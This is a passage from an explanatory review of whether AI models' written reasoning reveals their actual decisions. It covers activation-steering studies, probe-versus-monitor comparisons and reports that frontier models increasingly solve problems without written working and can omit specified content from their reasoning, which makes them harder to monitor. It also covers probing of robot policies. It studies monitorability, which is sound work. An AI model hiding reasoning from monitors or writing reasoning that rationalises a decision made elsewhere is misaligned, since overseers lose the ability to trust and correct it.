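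In a larger set of answers, the preferred move changed from a best move to a worse one 161 times. In 66 of those cases, the model answered all six questions about its current situation correctly both before and after. Those 66 mistakes must come from something other than getting the facts covered by the questions wrong, perhaps from planning the route.

Okcu and colleagues put a number on the mismatch, which they call the belief–action gap:

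gap = (highest expected value of any move) − (expected value of the move made)

An action's expected value combines the probes' estimate of the current situation with values inferred from the model's choices. In a worked example, moving right has an expected value of 2.47 and moving up 3.95, so an agent that moves right has a gap of 1.48, the difference between the two. Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to act without reasoning and 0.268 when it reasoned first.

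The researchers conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with what the model represents, but their measure is too weak to establish this. It relies on two sets of values, fitted separately for moves made with and without reasoning. The values predicted 45.2% of unseen moves with reasoning but only 29.2% without it, hardly better than the 25% expected from guessing among four moves. Values that predict the model's moves better will tend to produce a smaller gap between what the model represents and what it does, even if its decisions are no more consistent.

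### Editing activations instead of words

Changing the activations directly had much less effect than changing the text. The researchers edited the activations for up to the last 12 tokens of the reasoning so far. A classifier could predict fairly well from these activations how decided the model was. Pushing them in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as an equally large push in a random direction. Replacing all of them with activations from a different decision produced the intended move in 20.8% of cases.

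This contrast is partly due to scale. A borrowed trace can run to hundreds of tokens, whereas an activation edit leaves the rest of the original text for the model to use. The inserted sentence is a fairer comparison because it is also short, but it names the move explicitly. The classifier also detected how decided the model was, and this may not be stored in the same place as the move it preferred. Okcu and colleagues warn that the failed edits don't show that the activations are irrelevant.

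Editing activations worked better in Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues' *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), which studied software agents that decide whether to call a tool. The researchers averaged the activations just before the reasoning began, separately for requests where the model went on to call a tool (μ₊) and where it did not (μ₋). They then added a multiple α of the difference while the model was running:

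h′ = h + α(μ₊ − μ₋)

Here h is the original activation and h′ is the edited one. A negative α discourages tool calls. When the model reasoned, the strongest edits reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether the edit encouraged or discouraged tool calls. Edits using a direction from an unrelated task reversed no decisions.

The written reasoning often justified the new decision. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. The unedited model explained that it couldn't play music. The edited model concluded in its reasoning that it should set the volume to 100, then did so. The edit had caused the tool call, but the reasoning contained only a confused argument about the user's request.

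Esakkiraja and colleagues could also predict most decisions from activations before the first word of reasoning. Prediction alone is weaker evidence than the edits, because the wording of a request may already make the decision easy to guess. *Why2Speak* (2026) controls for this in a model that decides whether to intervene. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a probe of the model's activations before it reasoned scored 0.66, hardly better than the 0.63 achieved from the input text alone. With reasoning turned off, a probe at the same point scored 0.997. When this model reasons, it therefore seems to decide while writing its reasoning.

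Task difficulty may explain some of the disagreement. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared probes with a monitor that only read the text. On questions that mostly required recall, the probes could identify the final answer long before the monitor could. On graduate-level science questions, the two improved at more similar rates, and at almost identical rates for DeepSeek-R1. In the grid experiment, decisions with longer traces settled later, which fits this pattern if longer traces mean harder decisions. The same pattern in robots would suggest that the text reveals least about routine steps, but results from multiple-choice questions can't safely be extended to robots.

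### Hard problems without written working

The most capable language models need to write out less and less of their reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

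Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working, including some that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Newer models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网 notes that the institute gives no figures on how often models leave such content out in ordinary use, without being told to.

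In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented models' limited control over their written reasoning as reassuring for safety. A month later, the evaluation group METR (2026) reported that fine-tuning could increase that control, but said the effect on agents that take many steps was unclear.

Jeffrey Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, link unwritten reasoning to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The usual measure of success at this stage is perplexity:

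perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token)

Researchers at OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity are better at reasoning without writing it down, as are models with certain changes to their architecture. A perplexity of 8 means that a model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among eight tokens. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what its written reasoning shows. The researchers describe both abilities, reasoning without writing and controlling what the writing shows, as imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers further evidence for the link between perplexity and unwritten reasoning.

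If better pretraining reduces the need for written reasoning, traces could become less informative even if no developer intends it. But these results, like those of Scalena, Esakkiraja, Boppana and their colleagues, come from text tasks. None of the tests involved a robot, a car or a simulated household, and even Okcu and colleagues' agent only read a grid of characters.

The results for frontier models apply most directly to robots that such models control, and may apply only partly to other embodied agents. Many robot policies are far smaller than GPT-6 Astra and were trained to write short traces with fixed fields, so they may have little ability to choose what to leave out. However, they can often act well without any text, as Chen and colleagues' dropout policy did on LIBERO-90.

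### Force, timing and exact position

A robot's trace would be incomplete even if it included everything the policy could put into words. Zhong and colleagues point out that language is ambiguous and often too imprecise for fine control, especially when a robot has to press on something or handle a soft object. For example, "grasp the tomato" doesn't specify how hard to squeeze.

OpenVLA picks one of 256 levels for each of seven values, so specifying a movement takes 7 × 8 = 56 bits. The movement field in Embodied Chain-of-Thought is one of 729 stock phrases, so it supplies at most log₂ 729, or about 9.5, bits. By this rough count, even a correct phrase leaves more than 46 bits unspecified. Most of that detail makes no difference to the task, but some of it determines whether the fingers close around a handle or beside it.

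Timing is missing for a similar reason. DeepThinkVLA writes one thought for every ten time steps of movement, and a phrase such as "grasp the bowl" doesn't specify the step in which the fingers should close. Force may be missing from the action as well as the reasoning. OpenVLA's seven values describe a change in position, a rotation and the gripper's state, so the pressure on the tomato depends on the hardware and the tomato's resistance.

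Numbers can make text more precise. *EgoActor* (2026) presents a system that writes instructions for humanoid robots, such as "Move forward 0.26 meters" and "Turn left 30.0 degrees". This works for walking and turning, but the system uses ordinary language for handling objects. Numbers also help only if they are accurate, and VAGEN's Sokoban agent often wrote inaccurate coordinates.

### Reading robot policies from the inside

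Probes are another way to recover what a trace omits. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) noted that there was relatively little research on the internal workings of robot policies. Several groups have since studied them, mostly to detect failures or correct movements.

*ProbeAct* (2026) estimates an object's three-dimensional position from a policy's activations. A separate program then compares the object's movement with the robot's. If the gripper rises but the estimated position of the cup doesn't follow, the grasp has probably failed, and the program adjusts the next movements to help the robot recover. DeepThinkVLA's written reasoning got this kind of fact wrong when it described the robot as holding a moka pot while the gripper was empty.

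*Progress Probes P²* (2026) uses probes to predict task progress and approaching failure from the activations of π0.5. The probes worked better on π0.5 than on PaliGemma, the vision-language model it was built from. The paper proposes that learning to predict actions gives π0.5 internal signs of trouble that a model trained only on images and text lacks. If so, a second model that reads the trace and looks at the camera images might miss those signs too.

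Detecting a failure is easier than identifying its type. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) also tries to name the type of failure as soon as its probe raises an alarm. In one set of simulated tests on familiar tasks, its first guess was right 41% of the time, and the correct type was among its top three guesses 76% of the time. On unfamiliar tasks, those figures fell to 27% and 66%. These guesses would give an engineer a useful shortlist, but not a dependable explanation.

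Sometimes the information is present but the policy doesn't act on it. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that probes could recover a robot policy's grounding, the connection between words and what they refer to, with more than 99% accuracy. It concludes that the policy fails later, when it turns this information into movement. That is plausible, but as the grid experiment showed, a probe can find information the policy never uses.

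Editing activations can help settle that question. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) copies activations from one run into another to trace how π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, another robot policy, respond to changes in wording. *RoboIRS* (2026) changes activations while the robot is running, so that a trained policy can cope with unfamiliar variations of a task. It also describes earlier work in which researchers found internal directions linked to particular actions and used them to steer a policy without retraining it. Robot policies may therefore be easier to steer by editing activations than gpt-oss-20b was in the grid, at least where researchers can find the right direction.

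DeepThinkVLA would be a good policy for comparing a probe with a written trace. In Karnik and colleagues' tests, its traces were often wrong about whether the gripper held an object, and a simulator can supply the correct answer. A probe could predict whether the object was held from activations just before the first word of each trace, so it couldn't rely on what the policy had written. If the probe were right 95% of the time, the activations would contain the correct information even when the trace was wrong. If the probe did no better than the trace, the policy might not have detected the failed grasp, in which case its perception would have to improve before its written reasoning could.
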